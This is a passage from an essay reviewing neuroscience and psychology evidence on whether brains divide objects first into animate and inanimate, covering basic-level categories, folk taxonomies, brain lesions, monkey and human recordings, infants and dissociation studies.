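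The theory makes assumptions that limit how far it applies to networks trained on photographs. It treats all items as equally dissimilar at the input, but a photograph of a yellow bird resembles one of a yellow flower even before any learning. It also assumes that the starting weights are small. Finally, broad distinctions are the strongest only under certain patterns of similarity. Suppose each item has a similarity of 3 with itself, −1 with its partner and 0 with the other pair, so that a canary is less similar to a salmon than to an oak. The squared singular value is then 3 − 1 = 2 for animals against plants and 3 + 1 = 4 for canary against salmon, so the network would learn the fine distinction before the broad one.

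### Categories that start in the middle

That last case matters because a long tradition in psychology holds that people's categories do start in the middle of the hierarchy, with "dog" rather than "animal" or "terrier". Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, called this middle the basic level. They asked 200 students to list the attributes of objects. The students agreed on three attributes for furniture, an average of nine for tables, lamps and chairs, and just over ten for narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs. The step from "furniture" to "chair" therefore adds most of the information. In another experiment, students heard a name and then judged whether a picture matched it. When it did, they took 535 milliseconds for basic names, 591 for broader ones and 659 for narrower ones.

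The case for "dog" before "animal" is weaker than these numbers make it look, because the timing experiment used only musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture and vehicles. Rosch and colleagues had left out "animal" as a category because English speakers often use it to mean "mammal". When they listed attributes for living things, shared attributes were concentrated at the level of "tree", "fish" and "bird", one level higher than they had expected and not far below "plant" and "animal".

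Their experiments with children do include animals. A child saw three pictures and picked the two that were the same kind of thing. With two cats and a car, say, three-year-olds chose correctly 99% of the time. When the matching pair shared only a broader category, such as a cat and a fish, or a train and a motorcycle, three-year-olds were right 55% of the time, where guessing would give a third, and four-year-olds were right 96% of the time. This is evidence that children are slow to use "animal" as a basis for sorting. It does not show that they learn "cat" earlier, since a child who could only tell animals from vehicles would also pass the test with two cats and a car. Jean Mandler and colleagues found that children aged 18 to 30 months had broad categories of animals and vehicles without clear distinctions inside them.

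The position of this middle, or basic, level also depends on the perceiver. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) ask how much it reflects structure in the world and how much it reflects the perceiver's mind. Experts on birds or dogs recognise a particular species or breed as quickly as they recognise a bird or a dog. Atran (2002), in *Modular and cultural factors in biological understanding*, compared Americans from the Midwest with Itza' Maya from the Guatemalan rainforest. Many Americans recognise and recall living things most easily at the level of tree or bird. But when they have to guess which other organisms share a biological property, they prefer the level of oak or robin, as the Maya do. So the basic level, like the first division, falls in different places depending on how it is measured.

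### Languages without a word for "animal"

Folk taxonomies, the ways ordinary speakers classify plants and animals, supply a second argument for starting in the middle. A reader raised it in the debate over natural abstractions, in reply to a post by Sam and Jan that uses "tree" as its example of an abstraction. The reader objected that most preliterate cultures have a word for "tree" but none for "plant" or "animal", and that they build their taxonomies up and down from the middle.

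The objection draws on the anthropologist Brent Berlin. LON-CAPA's *Lecture 15. Ethnobiological classification* gives his general principle that languages usually do not name categories as broad as a kingdom. However, Medin, ojalehto and colleagues (2014), in *Relations*, cite Berlin for the claim that most languages do name the category of animals. The objection may therefore be better supported for the lack of a word for "plant" than for the lack of a word for "animal".

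Speakers can have a category without having a word for it. Berlin, Breedlove and Raven (1968), in *Covert Categories and Folk Taxonomies*, studied Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico. It has words for tree, vine, grass and herb, and these four classes cover about 80% of its plant names. Two speakers accepted a compound of "tree" and "vine" for plants in general and one of "snake" and "tiger" for animals. Most others understood the first as "woods" and the second as a few large four-legged mammals. Yet when the researchers wrote plant and animal names on slips of paper and asked which belonged together, speakers easily separated the plants from the animals.

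This is good evidence that people can have a category without having a word for it. It is weaker evidence that the division comes first, since the pile held only plants and animals and had no other equally obvious broad split. Atran calls plant and animal the most fundamental divisions of the living world, whether or not a language names them. But he also says the core of any folk taxonomy is the level of categories such as oak and robin. The two claims are compatible if "fundamental" refers to the top of the tree and "core" to the level people use most.

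Even when a language has a word for "animal", the word may not match animacy, because it often excludes people. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a puppet called both a dog and a bird "blickets". Three- and five-year-olds extended the word to other animals, but were as unlikely to apply it to a human as to a lifeless object. When the puppet used the word for a human and a dog, five-year-olds applied it to both people and animals, while three-year-olds answered at chance. The Indonesian word for "animal" always excludes people, whereas Czech appears to have one word that includes them and another that does not. Counting languages with a word for "animal" is therefore a poor way to measure how widespread the animate-inanimate division is.

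### Fast detection and the order of loss

Experiments on very fast recognition most directly challenge the claim that the basic level comes first. *Rapid gist perception of meaningful real-life scenes* describes the original study, in which people saw a scene for 20 milliseconds and reported whether it contained an animal. They were right 94% of the time, and their brain signals for scenes with and without animals diverged after about 150 milliseconds.

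Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, used this method to compare "animal" with "bird" and "dog". Participants released a button when they saw the target category and held it down otherwise. They took 40 to 65 milliseconds longer to decide that a picture showed a bird or a dog than to decide that it showed an animal. *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required* also reports faster and more accurate answers for the broader categories.

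Words may explain part of the conflict with the earlier results. Rosch's students heard a new name before every picture, while the participants of Macé and colleagues looked for the same category throughout a block of 96 pictures. McClelland, Rogers and Karalyn Patterson propose that the mind activates "animal" before "bird", but that "bird" then gains strength faster because birds resemble one another so closely, and can be ahead by the time a person has to use the word. This would allow both results, with the basic level coming first in naming and the broad one in seeing. The account is incomplete, since Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that people often learn the basic level first even with artificial categories whose frequency the experimenter controls.

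A further experiment complicates the reply. In the main comparison, half of the pictures without a bird or dog showed other animals, and these caused most of the errors. When Macé and colleagues removed all other animals, people detected dogs as quickly as they detected animals. They conclude that the visual system forms a coarse representation quickly and needs extra time for detail, and that the coarse representation is enough to find dogs when no other animals are shown. But dogs would also take longer to detect among other animals if no coarse representation came first and a dog were simply harder to tell from a fox than from a car. *Ultra Rapid Object Categorization* provides some evidence against that explanation, because it controlled for the similarity of the categories and still found a clear advantage for the broad level. The size of its effects depended on the background and on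 whether the objects were animals or vehicles, so the advantage is not a fixed property of vision.

The other reply comes from semantic dementia, in which the front part of the temporal lobes wastes away and people gradually lose their knowledge of words and things, while perception and memory for events stay largely intact until late. According to *The meaning of ‘life’ and other abstract words*, patients first fail to tell closely related items apart and eventually cannot identify objects even in general terms. *Frontotemporal dementias* gives the example of patients who can still name a cat, a dog and a horse but call a tiger a cat, a zebra a horse, or either one just an animal.

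These errors fit a hierarchy with "animal" near the top, but they also depend on familiarity and typicality, which *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* lists alongside breadth as things that protect a concept. "Cat" is no broader than "tiger", but it survives because patients know cats better and because cats are more typical animals. The disease is also not specific to one side of the animacy division. Chen, Lambon Ralph and Rogers (2017), in *A unified model of human semantic knowledge and its disorders*, note that it impairs knowledge of both animals and manufactured objects. They reproduced this in a network by cutting connections to a central layer that served every kind of object.

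The order in which people lose distinctions is also uncertain evidence of the order in which they learned them. A broad distinction rests on many properties, so it should outlast a fine one as damage spreads, regardless of which the person learned first. Someone who learned "dog" before "animal" could lose the two words in the same order as someone who learned "animal" first.

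## The animate-inanimate division in visual cortex

Semantic dementia gradually impairs knowledge of all kinds of things, but other brain damage can be more selective. Warrington and Shallice (1984), in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, described four patients recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that had damaged both temporal lobes. All four could identify objects much better than living things.

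One of them, J.B.R., was a 23-year-old electronics student. He identified 6% of 48 pictures of animals and plants and 90% of 48 pictures of inanimate objects. The gap was nearly as wide when he only heard the names (8% and 79%). He described a compass as "tools for telling direction you are going", but he described a daffodil only as a "plant" and did not know what a parrot was. He could match photographs of the same object from usual and unusual angles without a mistake, so poor eyesight was not the reason. Another patient, a naval officer called S.B.Y., identified 75% of the objects and none of the living things.

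Warrington and Shallice tested whether familiarity explained the gap, since people see towels more often than ostriches. They showed S.B.Y. drawings that had standard familiarity ratings. He identified 60% of the objects and 13% of the animals, and the difference remained significant after they accounted for familiarity.

The losses did not follow animacy closely, though. Plants counted as living things in these tests, and J.B.R. also had great trouble with food. When he tried to define 12 words from each of 26 categories, the results were uneven on both sides of the animate-inanimate boundary:

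| Category | J.B.R., words defined out of 12 | Healthy control |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 10 | 11 |
| Tools | 8 | 11 |
| Animals | 6 | 11 |
| Insects | 3 | 10 |
| Musical instruments | 2 | 12 |
| Precious stones | 1 | 8 |
| Fruit | 0 | 9 |
| Trees | 0 | 8 |

He knew more about animals than about musical instruments. Given how common the words were, his score for musical instruments was significantly lower than expected, but his score for animals was not.

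The dominant explanation in the 1990s was that the brain stores sensory and functional knowledge separately. On this view, people tell living things apart mainly by how they look and tools by what they do, so damage to sensory knowledge most affects knowledge of living things. Musical instruments could fit this account if people distinguish them largely by appearance and sound. In *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain*, Caramazza and Shelton (1998) argued instead that evolution produced separate systems for knowledge of animate and inanimate things, and that damage can affect one and spare the other.

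Some later cases fit their proposal better than others. *Neural subsystems for object knowledge* describes K.R., who could not name animals but had no difficulty with other living things or with objects. K.R. could not say what colour an elephant is but could pick out the correctly coloured animals in a set of pictures, so the loss was in verbal knowledge and not in vision. *Questioning the living/nonliving dichotomy* (Siri, Kensinger and colleagues) describes a patient who had severe difficulty naming fruit, vegetables and musical instruments but whose knowledge of animals was partly intact. Mahon and Caramazza (2009) give examples of disproportionate losses for animals, for fruit and vegetables, for other people and for non-living things.

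The opposite pattern, a greater loss for artefacts than for living things, is rarer. A review of 79 informative cases counted 18 patients with this pattern and 61 with a greater loss for biological categories. Difficulty alone can't explain losses in both directions, so the brain does keep some kinds of knowledge apart, including knowledge of animals. But these cases are weak evidence about which division comes first in visual cortex, because we can't infer an order from separate losses and the patients also had trouble with spoken words.

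### The tree from monkey neurons

*Object Category Structure in Response Patterns of Neuronal Population* (Kiani, Esteky and colleagues, 2007) provides the best-known evidence that animacy is the first division in visual cortex. The team recorded 674 neurons in the front part of IT in two macaques while the monkeys looked at 1,084 pictures of isolated objects. Nobody had trained the monkeys to sort pictures, but they had lived in people's homes and then in zoos, so they had probably seen many of the objects before.

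The researchers built an average-linkage tree from the responses, and its top split separated animate from inanimate pictures, both in each monkey and in the combined data. The animate branch held 94% of the animate pictures, and 90% of the pictures on it were animate. The researchers measured fit by averaging these two figures, which gave 0.92. A random set of the same size would score 0.72, because the group containing all the pictures always includes the whole set.

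Further down, the animate branch divided into faces, bodies and hands. Faces split into primates and other animals, and primate faces into humans and monkeys. The bodies of people, birds and four-legged animals grouped together, while those of fish, reptiles and insects formed a separate group. The inanimate branch had almost no structure of this kind. Cars formed a group, but furniture, tools, fruit and flowers did not. Kiani and colleagues suggest that these categories matter little to a monkey. Monkey IT may therefore be better described as separating several kinds of animal from everything else than as having two equal categories.

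The researchers tried to reproduce the tree from simpler visual similarities, but neither pixel colours nor a simulation of V1 produced the categories. Nor did 674 artificial units, each tuned to a randomly chosen picture from the set. These results rule out the crudest explanations but leave many others, such as curvature or the presence of a face.

Even in these data, the first division left much of the variation unexplained. A flat map of the pictures, which clearly separated faces, bodies, hands and inanimate objects, explained only about 35% of the variance in the distances. Single neurons also separated the categories much less clearly than the population did. Only 255 of the 674 neurons responded significantly more to one category or combination of categories than to all others, and even their responses to preferred and other pictures overlapped heavily.

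*Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* reports a different tree from another sample of monkey neurons. Animate and inanimate objects were spread equally across the first two branches, and forcing the pictures into two clusters also mixed them. A linear classifier, which separates two sets using a weighted sum of the neurons' responses, could still tell animate from inanimate pictures better than chance because faces and four-legged animals each formed a compact group. With so many neurons, the classifier could find a boundary with both groups on one side, even though they were not close to each other.

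This result contradicts the claim that animacy is always the top split in monkey IT. It also affects how to interpret the many experiments in which researchers decode animacy from brain activity, because decoding, like linear prediction, can succeed even if animacy is a minor division or different animals evoke quite different patterns. The choice of pictures may explain part of the disagreement, since 145 of the 1,084 pictures in the 2007 experiment showed faces, which evoke unusually similar patterns.

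### The same 92 pictures in people and monkeys

Kriegeskorte and colleagues took their monkey data from the 2007 recordings, so their monkey tree is not an independent finding. Their new evidence came from human VTC, where the tree also split first into animate and inanimate objects, with clusters of faces and bodies on the animate side. A few pictures were misplaced.

Across all pairs of pictures, the human and monkey distances correlated at 0.49. The division between animate and inanimate pictures could produce such a correlation by itself, so the researchers also calculated the correlation within smaller sets of pictures.

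| Pairs of pictures | Human-monkey correlation |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
| Both showing humans | 0.66 |
| Both showing other animals | 0.35 |
| Both showing human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |

The two species therefore agree about much more than the animate-inanimate boundary, and they agree best about animate things. The missing correlation for human faces may reflect the small set of 12 pictures, or each species may represent the faces of its own kind in a special way. People and monkeys agreed least on the pictures of an eggplant and the back of a human head, the only two that the human volunteers had called ambiguous. This suggests that the patterns depend partly on what the viewer takes the object to be.

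The researchers measured the boundary by converting the distances to percentiles and subtracting the average for pairs on the same side from the average for pairs that cross it. The difference was 36 percentile points in human VTC. In early visual cortex it was 7, 5 or 2 points, depending on how many voxels they included, and the 2-point difference was not significant. The division therefore arises largely in later processing. But VTC also keeps some of the earlier organisation, since the distances in the two regions correlated at 0.38. Pictures with similar shapes tend to evoke similar patterns in both.

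The division did not depend on the best-known specialised areas either. The category structure remained when the researchers excluded the fusiform face area and the main area for places from the analysis.

A later experiment scanned awake monkeys while they viewed pictures of isolated objects, so that both species could be compared using blood flow. The patterns in IT again separated animate from inanimate things, with a cluster of faces on the animate side. The match between the species is therefore not an artifact of comparing blood flow in humans with spikes in monkeys.

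### The map from lateral to medial cortex

In human VTC, the animate-inanimate division runs roughly from the outer side towards the midline. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Animate Categories Show Higher Cross-Duration Representational Selectivity in Ventral Occipitotemporal Cortex*, summarise the usual finding that faces, bodies and animals evoke stronger responses in the lateral part, while scenes, buildings and tools more often involve the medial part.

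Wang and Lu describe earlier work that estimated what each voxel responds to. Voxels that preferred living things formed a dense zone just in front of the early visual areas, which included the areas for faces and bodies. Voxels that preferred non-living objects were more scattered and lay mostly in small regions along the zone's upper and lower edges. The animate side of the map is therefore more coherent than the inanimate side, as in the monkey tree.

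Wang and Lu's own experiment tested whether this coherence survives when people barely see the picture. Participants saw pictures from four animate and four inanimate categories for either 33 or 500 milliseconds, each followed by a scrambled image that cut short processing. Their task was to spot images with no object in them. For each category, Wang and Lu measured how much better the activity pattern from brief viewing matched the pattern from long viewing of the same category than those of the other categories. In the 18 people with usable data, the match was more specific for animate categories, even when pictures of human heads were excluded. Pictures within an animate category also resembled each other more, but this explained only part of the advantage.

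Eight categories and 18 people are a narrow basis for a claim about vision in general, but data for a broader test exist. In *A large-scale fMRI dataset for the visual processing of naturalistic scenes*, Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2023) scanned 30 people as they viewed photographs, 57,120 in total. Each person saw at least 1,000 different photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, including one from each of its 1,000 categories. Nine people saw 4,000.

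The task in these sessions complicates any conclusion about animacy, because attending to a distinction can strengthen it. After each photograph, participants pressed a button with the right thumb if the most prominent object was animate and with the left thumb if it was inanimate. Making that decision could itself have sharpened the difference between responses to animate and inanimate objects. A separate session avoided this problem by having the nine people who had seen the most photographs view 120 pictures of everyday scenes ten times each, while only having to notice when a dot changed colour. An animate-inanimate map that appeared in both kinds of session would be more convincing than one that appeared only when people were sorting by animacy.

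### When the division appears in the response

Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measure the brain's electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head. They locate activity poorly but track it from one millisecond to the next. According to *Representational dynamics of the main dimensions of object space*, object categories become distinguishable in these signals as early as 100 milliseconds after a picture appears. The study also found that the difference between faces and bodies follows the same time course as differences among kinds of animal, while animacy follows a different one. So the distinctions in the monkey tree are unlikely to be successive steps of one process that starts with "animate".

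Recordings from single neurons provide more direct evidence for this. Earlier work had suggested that IT neurons signal coarse information, such as the presence of a face, before fine information, such as whose face it is. Dehaqani, Vahabie and Esteky (2016) noted that this does not explain why people often respond fastest to categories in the middle of the hierarchy. In their recordings from monkeys, middle-level categories such as human faces became distinguishable before the animate-inanimate division did, so animacy was not the first division to appear in these neurons.

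People detect "animal" faster than "dog", which seems to conflict with this, but the two measures are different. A person can report an animal as soon as the brain has detected a face or a four-legged body, even if different animals do not yet evoke similar patterns.

The signal also reaches regions beyond the visual areas, where it behaves differently. Rogers, Cox and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy*, studied the underside of the front of the temporal lobe, a region that connects what people see with what they know. Eight patients awaiting epilepsy surgery each had 16 to 24 electrodes on the surface of this region in the left hemisphere. They named line drawings of animate and inanimate things while the researchers recorded voltages a thousand times a second.

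For each patient, the researchers trained 160 classifiers to distinguish animate from inanimate drawings, each on a different 50-millisecond stretch of the recording. They then tested every classifier on all 160 stretches. If animacy had a fixed code, a classifier trained early in the response would also work later. Classifiers succeeded from about 200 milliseconds onward, roughly a second before the patients began to speak, but the early ones worked only on stretches close to the ones they were trained on. Classifiers trained later worked over longer periods.

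For example, suppose that one group of neurons, A, begins to favour mammals over tools only halfway through the response, while another group, B, responds more to tools at first and more to mammals later. A researcher who reads both groups together can tell mammals from tools at every moment, though the rule for doing so keeps changing. If the researcher instead averages B's activity over the whole response, as an fMRI scan does, B's early and late preferences cancel out, and B wrongly appears to have nothing to do with animacy.

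Rogers and colleagues found the same sequence of short-lived classifiers in a simulated network whose layers passed activity back and forth, but only in its deepest layer. Simpler networks kept a stable code. In the patients, too, the code was steadier towards the back of the temporal lobe and changed more towards the front. This fits the orderly map in VTC, but it means fMRI may underestimate how much information about animacy the front of the temporal lobe carries. The experiment compared only animate with inanimate drawings, so it does not show how that division ranks against others.

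### Dogs, and monkeys that sort pictures

Humans and macaques are both primates that rely heavily on vision, so a team in Budapest looked for the division in dogs. They scanned 15 pet dogs, trained to lie still, and 13 people while both groups watched short videos of dogs, people, cats and cars. In both species, areas beyond early visual cortex responded more strongly to the animals and people than to the cars, and the patterns of activity also differed between the animate and inanimate videos. The researchers had balanced the videos for brightness, colour and amount of motion.

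In the dogs' brains, the areas that responded to dogs, to people and to cats overlapped less than they did in human brains, so the dogs had a smaller shared area for animate things. Cars were also the only inanimate category, and a brain that separates cars from animals may not group cars with other inanimate things, such as chairs and rocks.

Other experiments with dogs give mixed support. *Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas are present in the dog* reports that animate pictures evoked more consistent activity patterns than inanimate ones in both dogs and people. In another study, a classifier could separate moving animate things from inanimate ones using human brain activity, but failed with dog brain activity. The distinction probably extends beyond primates, but there is little evidence that it is the main division in a dog's visual cortex.

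Brain patterns also don't show whether an animal can use the division. In 2026, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported teaching three rhesus monkeys to sort pictures on a touchscreen. The monkeys dragged each picture into one of two boxes and received juice for correct choices. The first rule was to separate animate from inanimate things in a set of 96 grey photographs. All three monkeys did better than chance on the first day and reached about 90% within four to six days, after seeing each picture only 10 to 20 times. They also sorted new pictures well the first time they saw them.

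The monkeys could apply what they had learned to new pictures, so they had not simply memorised examples. In a larger test with photographs from the THINGS database, they trained on 100 pictures and then saw thousands more, each only once. Except for fish, they sorted kinds of object that had never appeared in training about as well as new pictures of familiar kinds. The monkeys' mistakes in the first experiment were often understandable. For example, they did poorly with a coiled snake and with a roast chicken, which the researchers counted as inanimate.

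Further tests narrowed down which features the monkeys were using. They succeeded with cartoons that lacked natural textures, silhouettes that showed no face and close-ups that left out the legs, so no single cue explains their performance. They failed with pictures that kept only mid-level features, such as texture and rough form, without a recognisable object. They could still have relied on a combination of visible features, because silhouettes keep the outline of the whole animal.

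The monkeys learned other rules just as readily. They took a few days each to learn to separate natural things from artificial ones, mammals from reptiles and amphibians, and tools from electronics, although by then they had had more practice with the task. They also learned to sort big things from small ones. But they had trouble separating things related to fire from things related to water, and they could only guess whether new objects came from Western or Eastern cultures. These results don't show that animacy is special among the distinctions a monkey can see. They also don't show that monkeys divide the world this way on their own, because the monkeys were rewarded with juice for following the rule. In an earlier experiment in which monkeys matched objects to a sample, the objects they confused did not clearly depend on animacy.

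### Blindness, deprivation and infancy

Adult monkeys and people have seen animals all their lives, so their brains may have learned the division from what they saw. Bradford Mahon, Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues tested this in 2009 by scanning sighted people and people born blind while they judged the size of things from their spoken names. VTC had a similar layout in both groups, with responses to non-living things towards the midline.

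In 2017, Job van den Hurk and colleagues played sounds related to faces, bodies, objects and scenes to people born blind. Each category evoked a different pattern of activity in VTC, and these patterns were similar enough to those that pictures evoke in sighted people for the researchers to predict one from the other. The results show that the layout doesn't require vision, but not that it is innate, because blind people learn about animals and tools through touch, sound and conversation. The connections between VTC and the rest of the brain could also produce the layout, for example if the medial part is linked to regions that guide movement through space.

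Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues got a different result when they raised macaques that never saw a face. These monkeys did not develop the usual patches of cortex that respond to faces, but they did develop patches for other categories, including hands. Since faces form a compact part of the animate cluster in the 2007 and 2008 experiments, the strength of the animate-inanimate division may depend considerably on what an animal has looked at. Both sets of findings would be compatible with a coarse layout that forms without vision and finer patches that need it.

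A third approach is to test infants. In a 2022 study, Céline Spriet and colleagues showed pairs of pictures to infants aged 4, 10 and 19 months, and used the difference in looking time to measure how dissimilar the two things were to the child. At four months, looking time depended mainly on how eye-catching the pictures were. By ten months it followed the animate-inanimate distinction, the first of the tested categories to appear in this measure, and by 19 months it reflected many of the finer categories that adult visual cortex separates.

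Infants' brains may distinguish categories before their looking behaviour does. Cliona O'Doherty and colleagues scanned more than a hundred awake two-month-olds as they looked at pictures from 12 categories, and found that patterns in VTC already distinguished categories. This information may not yet have guided the infants' looking, or the looking measure may have been too crude to detect it. The result cannot separate what infants are born with from what they have learned, because two-month-olds have already seen a great many faces. The patterns could also distinguish the categories without dividing them first by animacy.

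### Many dimensions, and food

Most of these experiments tested how well one chosen boundary fits the data. Animacy looks less dominant when researchers test many distinctions together. Oliver Contier, Chris Baker and Martin Hebart did this in the study that combined brain scans of three volunteers with millions of similarity judgements. They used the judgements to derive 66 dimensions along which people compare objects, including some for animals, food, colour and shape. They then estimated how strongly each voxel responded to each dimension. Responses to the dimensions were spread widely over visual cortex, and even areas known for a single category responded to several dimensions.

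This finding weakens the idea that the cortex first splits objects into two classes and then subdivides each, because a voxel that responds somewhat to animals, somewhat to round things and somewhat to food does not fit on a single branch of such a hierarchy. It does not refute the tree from monkey IT, since animacy can still be the largest of many dimensions.

Food is the clearest case of a major distinction that the animate-inanimate contrast misses. Bougou and colleagues list it among the things that parts of human visual cortex respond to selectively, along with faces, bodies, scenes, hands and letter strings. Some of the evidence comes from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains scans of eight people who viewed tens of thousands of photographs. Meenakshi Khosla, Apurva Ratan Murty and Nancy Kanwisher searched these data for the main patterns of response without specifying any categories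 beforehand. They found one for food, along with the expected ones for faces, bodies, places and words.

Earlier experiments could easily have missed this, because researchers who compare animals with objects put an apple in the same class as a hammer. Pictures of food did not form a separate group in the monkey tree, but J.B.R. could no longer identify food, animals or plants, while he could still identify most manufactured objects.

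## What property the cortex is separating

Visual cortex might separate animals from everything else, which would group an apple tree with a hammer, or living things from lifeless ones, which would group the tree with a dog. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities with most picture sets, because the animate pictures show things that are alive, look like animals, pursue aims, move by themselves and behave unpredictably, while most of the inanimate pictures show things with none of these properties. Premise 2 holds that the cortex separates animacy and not a property that merely accompanies it. Testing this requires things that have some of the properties without the others, such as a tree, a toy dog or a geyser.

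### Five properties that usually occur together

In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, Jozwik, Najarro and colleagues (2022) tried to separate five properties: being alive, looking like an animal, having agency (the capacity to act on one's own aims), moving by oneself and being unpredictable. A thing can have or lack each property, which makes 32 combinations. The researchers asked 11 people to name things that fit each combination and got names for 29 of them. Another 26 people then rated 300 photographs of the named things on each property, from −10 to 10.

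A computer program selected 128 of these photographs so that the five sets of ratings were as independent as possible. It began with random selections, kept the best ones, and mixed and altered them over 10,000 rounds. In the final set, the highest correlation between any two properties was 0.36, compared with 0.64 for photographs picked at random. The photographs include people, organs, plants, robots, toys, vehicles, fire and waves.

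Nineteen people viewed the pictures during EEG and fMRI recordings and later arranged them on a screen by similarity. They rated the pictures on the five properties last, so that the ratings could not draw their attention to those properties during the earlier tasks. Jozwik and colleagues then turned the ratings for each property into a dissimilarity matrix and compared it with the matrices from the arrangements and the recordings.

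| Property | Similarity arrangements | EEG | Early visual cortex (V1) | Later visual areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being alive | match | no match | no match | no match |
| Looking like an animal | match | match | no match | weak match |
| Having agency | match | weak match | weak match in one part | match |
| Moving by oneself | match | weak match | match | match |
| Being unpredictable | match | weak match | match | match |

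Dictionaries define "animate" mainly as being alive. This property accounted for about half of the explainable variation in people's arrangements, so people know which things are alive and use that knowledge to compare them. But the property did not match the activity in any part of the visual system. Poor ratings can't be the reason, because the same ratings matched the arrangements well.

Because the properties still overlapped a little, the researchers also calculated what each one adds to the other four. They fitted the brain's distances with all five properties and then with one left out:

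unique contribution = *R*²(all five) − *R*²(the other four),

where *R*² is the share of variation that the fit explains. Suppose two properties each explain 8% alone and 10% together. Each then has a unique contribution of 2%, and the remaining 6% counts for neither. In the EEG data, only looking like an animal had a unique contribution, between 237 and 301 milliseconds after the picture appeared. It remained when the researchers also included the first layer of AlexNet, which responds to simple features such as edges and colours.

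Agency ratings matched brain scans of the later visual areas, but the picture set is a poor test of agency. Only three of the 128 pictures, two of adults and one of a late-stage human fetus, had a positive average rating for agency. A brain area that merely responded differently to people could produce much of the same match. Participants also disagreed more about agency than about any other property, especially for robots.

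The matches in V1 are another reason for caution, because such an early area is unlikely to represent unpredictability. Jozwik and colleagues suggest that unpredictable things attract attention, which could change early responses. A simpler possibility is that fire, smoke and waves have distinctive textures. Some of the matches remained after the AlexNet control, but one layer of one network does not capture every simple feature.

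Unlike the patterns for the 92 photographs, the patterns in this experiment did not form an animate and an inanimate cluster. The researchers attribute this to the choice of pictures. Most everyday things are low on all five properties or high on all five, so a set of them falls into two groups. The new set consists mostly of things between those extremes. Even general ratings of how animate each thing is matched the patterns in only one of the six main visual areas the researchers examined. This suggests that much of the sharp division in earlier experiments came from pictures in which several properties varied together.

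The fMRI correlations were all small, roughly 0.1 at most, so the researchers could have missed a weak effect of being alive. Being alive also overlapped with agency in this set. But if visual cortex mainly separated living things from nonliving ones, the effect of being alive should have been easier to find than the effects of the other four properties, and it was the only one the researchers did not find.

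### A gradient from people to insects

A beetle and a monkey are both animals, but the beetle may evoke brain activity more like that evoked by a hammer. *The representation of biological classes in the human brain* (2012) reports scans of people looking at photographs of two insects, two birds and two primates. Activity patterns in the later visual areas grouped the species by biological class, in line with people's judgements of how closely related they are. The classes also formed a gradient from primates to insects, and the insects partly engaged areas that normally respond to inanimate objects. Long Sha and colleagues reported a similar gradient in 2015, again with insects close to artefacts.

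Such a gradient can move the first division away from the boundary between animals and objects. Suppose a hammer lies at 0, a ladybird at 1, a duck at 4 and a monkey at 5 along the main direction in the patterns. These numbers are invented, but their order matches the experiments. Clustering would group the ladybird with the hammer and the duck with the monkey, so the first division would fall between the ladybird and the duck. A test would still detect a difference across the animate-inanimate boundary, because the average distance is larger for pairs that cross it (about 3.3) than for pairs of animals (about 2.7).

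Thorat and colleagues asked what determines an animal's place on the gradient. From 40 animals, they chose 12 for which looking like an animal was nearly unrelated to having a mind. To measure looks, they first trained a classifier to separate animate from inanimate pictures using the last layer of VGG-16, and scored each animal by its distance from the boundary. They also timed how quickly people found an odd picture among 15 identical ones. People take longer when the odd picture resembles the rest, so the times measure how similar two things look. To measure minds, they had 16 people rate how much each animal thinks and feels.

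The researchers then scanned 17 participants and scored each animal's VTC pattern by its distance from the boundary between animate and inanimate things, which they had set using other pictures. Pictures of people produced the most animate patterns, while reptiles and insects were, on average, on the inanimate side. These scores correlated with looks (Kendall's τ = 0.23) and with minds (0.30). Each correlation remained after the researchers controlled for the other property, at 0.12 for looks and 0.23 for minds. Combining the two gave a correlation of 0.37, close to the noise ceiling of 0.39. Looks mattered more towards the back of VTC, and minds towards the front.

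Thorat and colleagues conclude that the two properties together fully explain the gradient, but "fully" is too strong given 12 animals and a ceiling this low. The evidence that each property contributes separately is stronger, since the correlation with minds remained positive in every participant after the researchers removed the effect of looks.

*Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* (2021) gives a different explanation, which doesn't involve minds. The researchers showed the faces and bodies of 24 animals, from mammals to invertebrates, in separate pictures. Most of the variation in the patterns followed how closely an animal's face or body resembled a human one. The animal's rank in an intuitive hierarchy, with mammals at the top and invertebrates at the bottom, usually explained nothing further. On this account, the pattern for a monkey is further from the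 pattern for a hammer than a beetle's is because a monkey's face and limbs partly activate the large areas of visual cortex for human faces and bodies.

This may also explain the result of Thorat and colleagues. People tend to attribute richer minds to animals that resemble people, and neither of the two measures of appearance measured that resemblance. Animals such as dolphins could help decide between the explanations, because people attribute minds to them although their bodies look nothing like ours. An experiment would need many such animals, along with others that look somewhat human but seem to have little mental life.

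*Representational dynamics of the main dimensions of object space* adds evidence about timing from EEG recordings of 25 people who viewed the same pictures of animals, along with six pictures of orchids, mushrooms, and fruit or vegetables. The differences between faces and bodies followed the same time course as those among kinds of animal, and both peaked about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. This fits the idea that the gradient among animals comes from the areas for faces and bodies. The difference between animate and inanimate pictures built up later and more gradually.

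That later signal can't reflect a difference between biological and manufactured things, because all six inanimate pictures showed plants, parts of plants or fungi. The brain responded differently to animals than to these other living things, even in a set where the gradient among animals has a separate explanation. Six pictures are too few to show why, and they may differ from the animals in simple features such as outline.

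### A mug shaped like a cow

A mug shaped like a cow looks like an animal but isn't one. Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, collected nine sets of three pictures. Each set contained an animal, an ordinary object and a lookalike, which was the same kind of object shaped like the animal. One set had a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug, and another had a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring.

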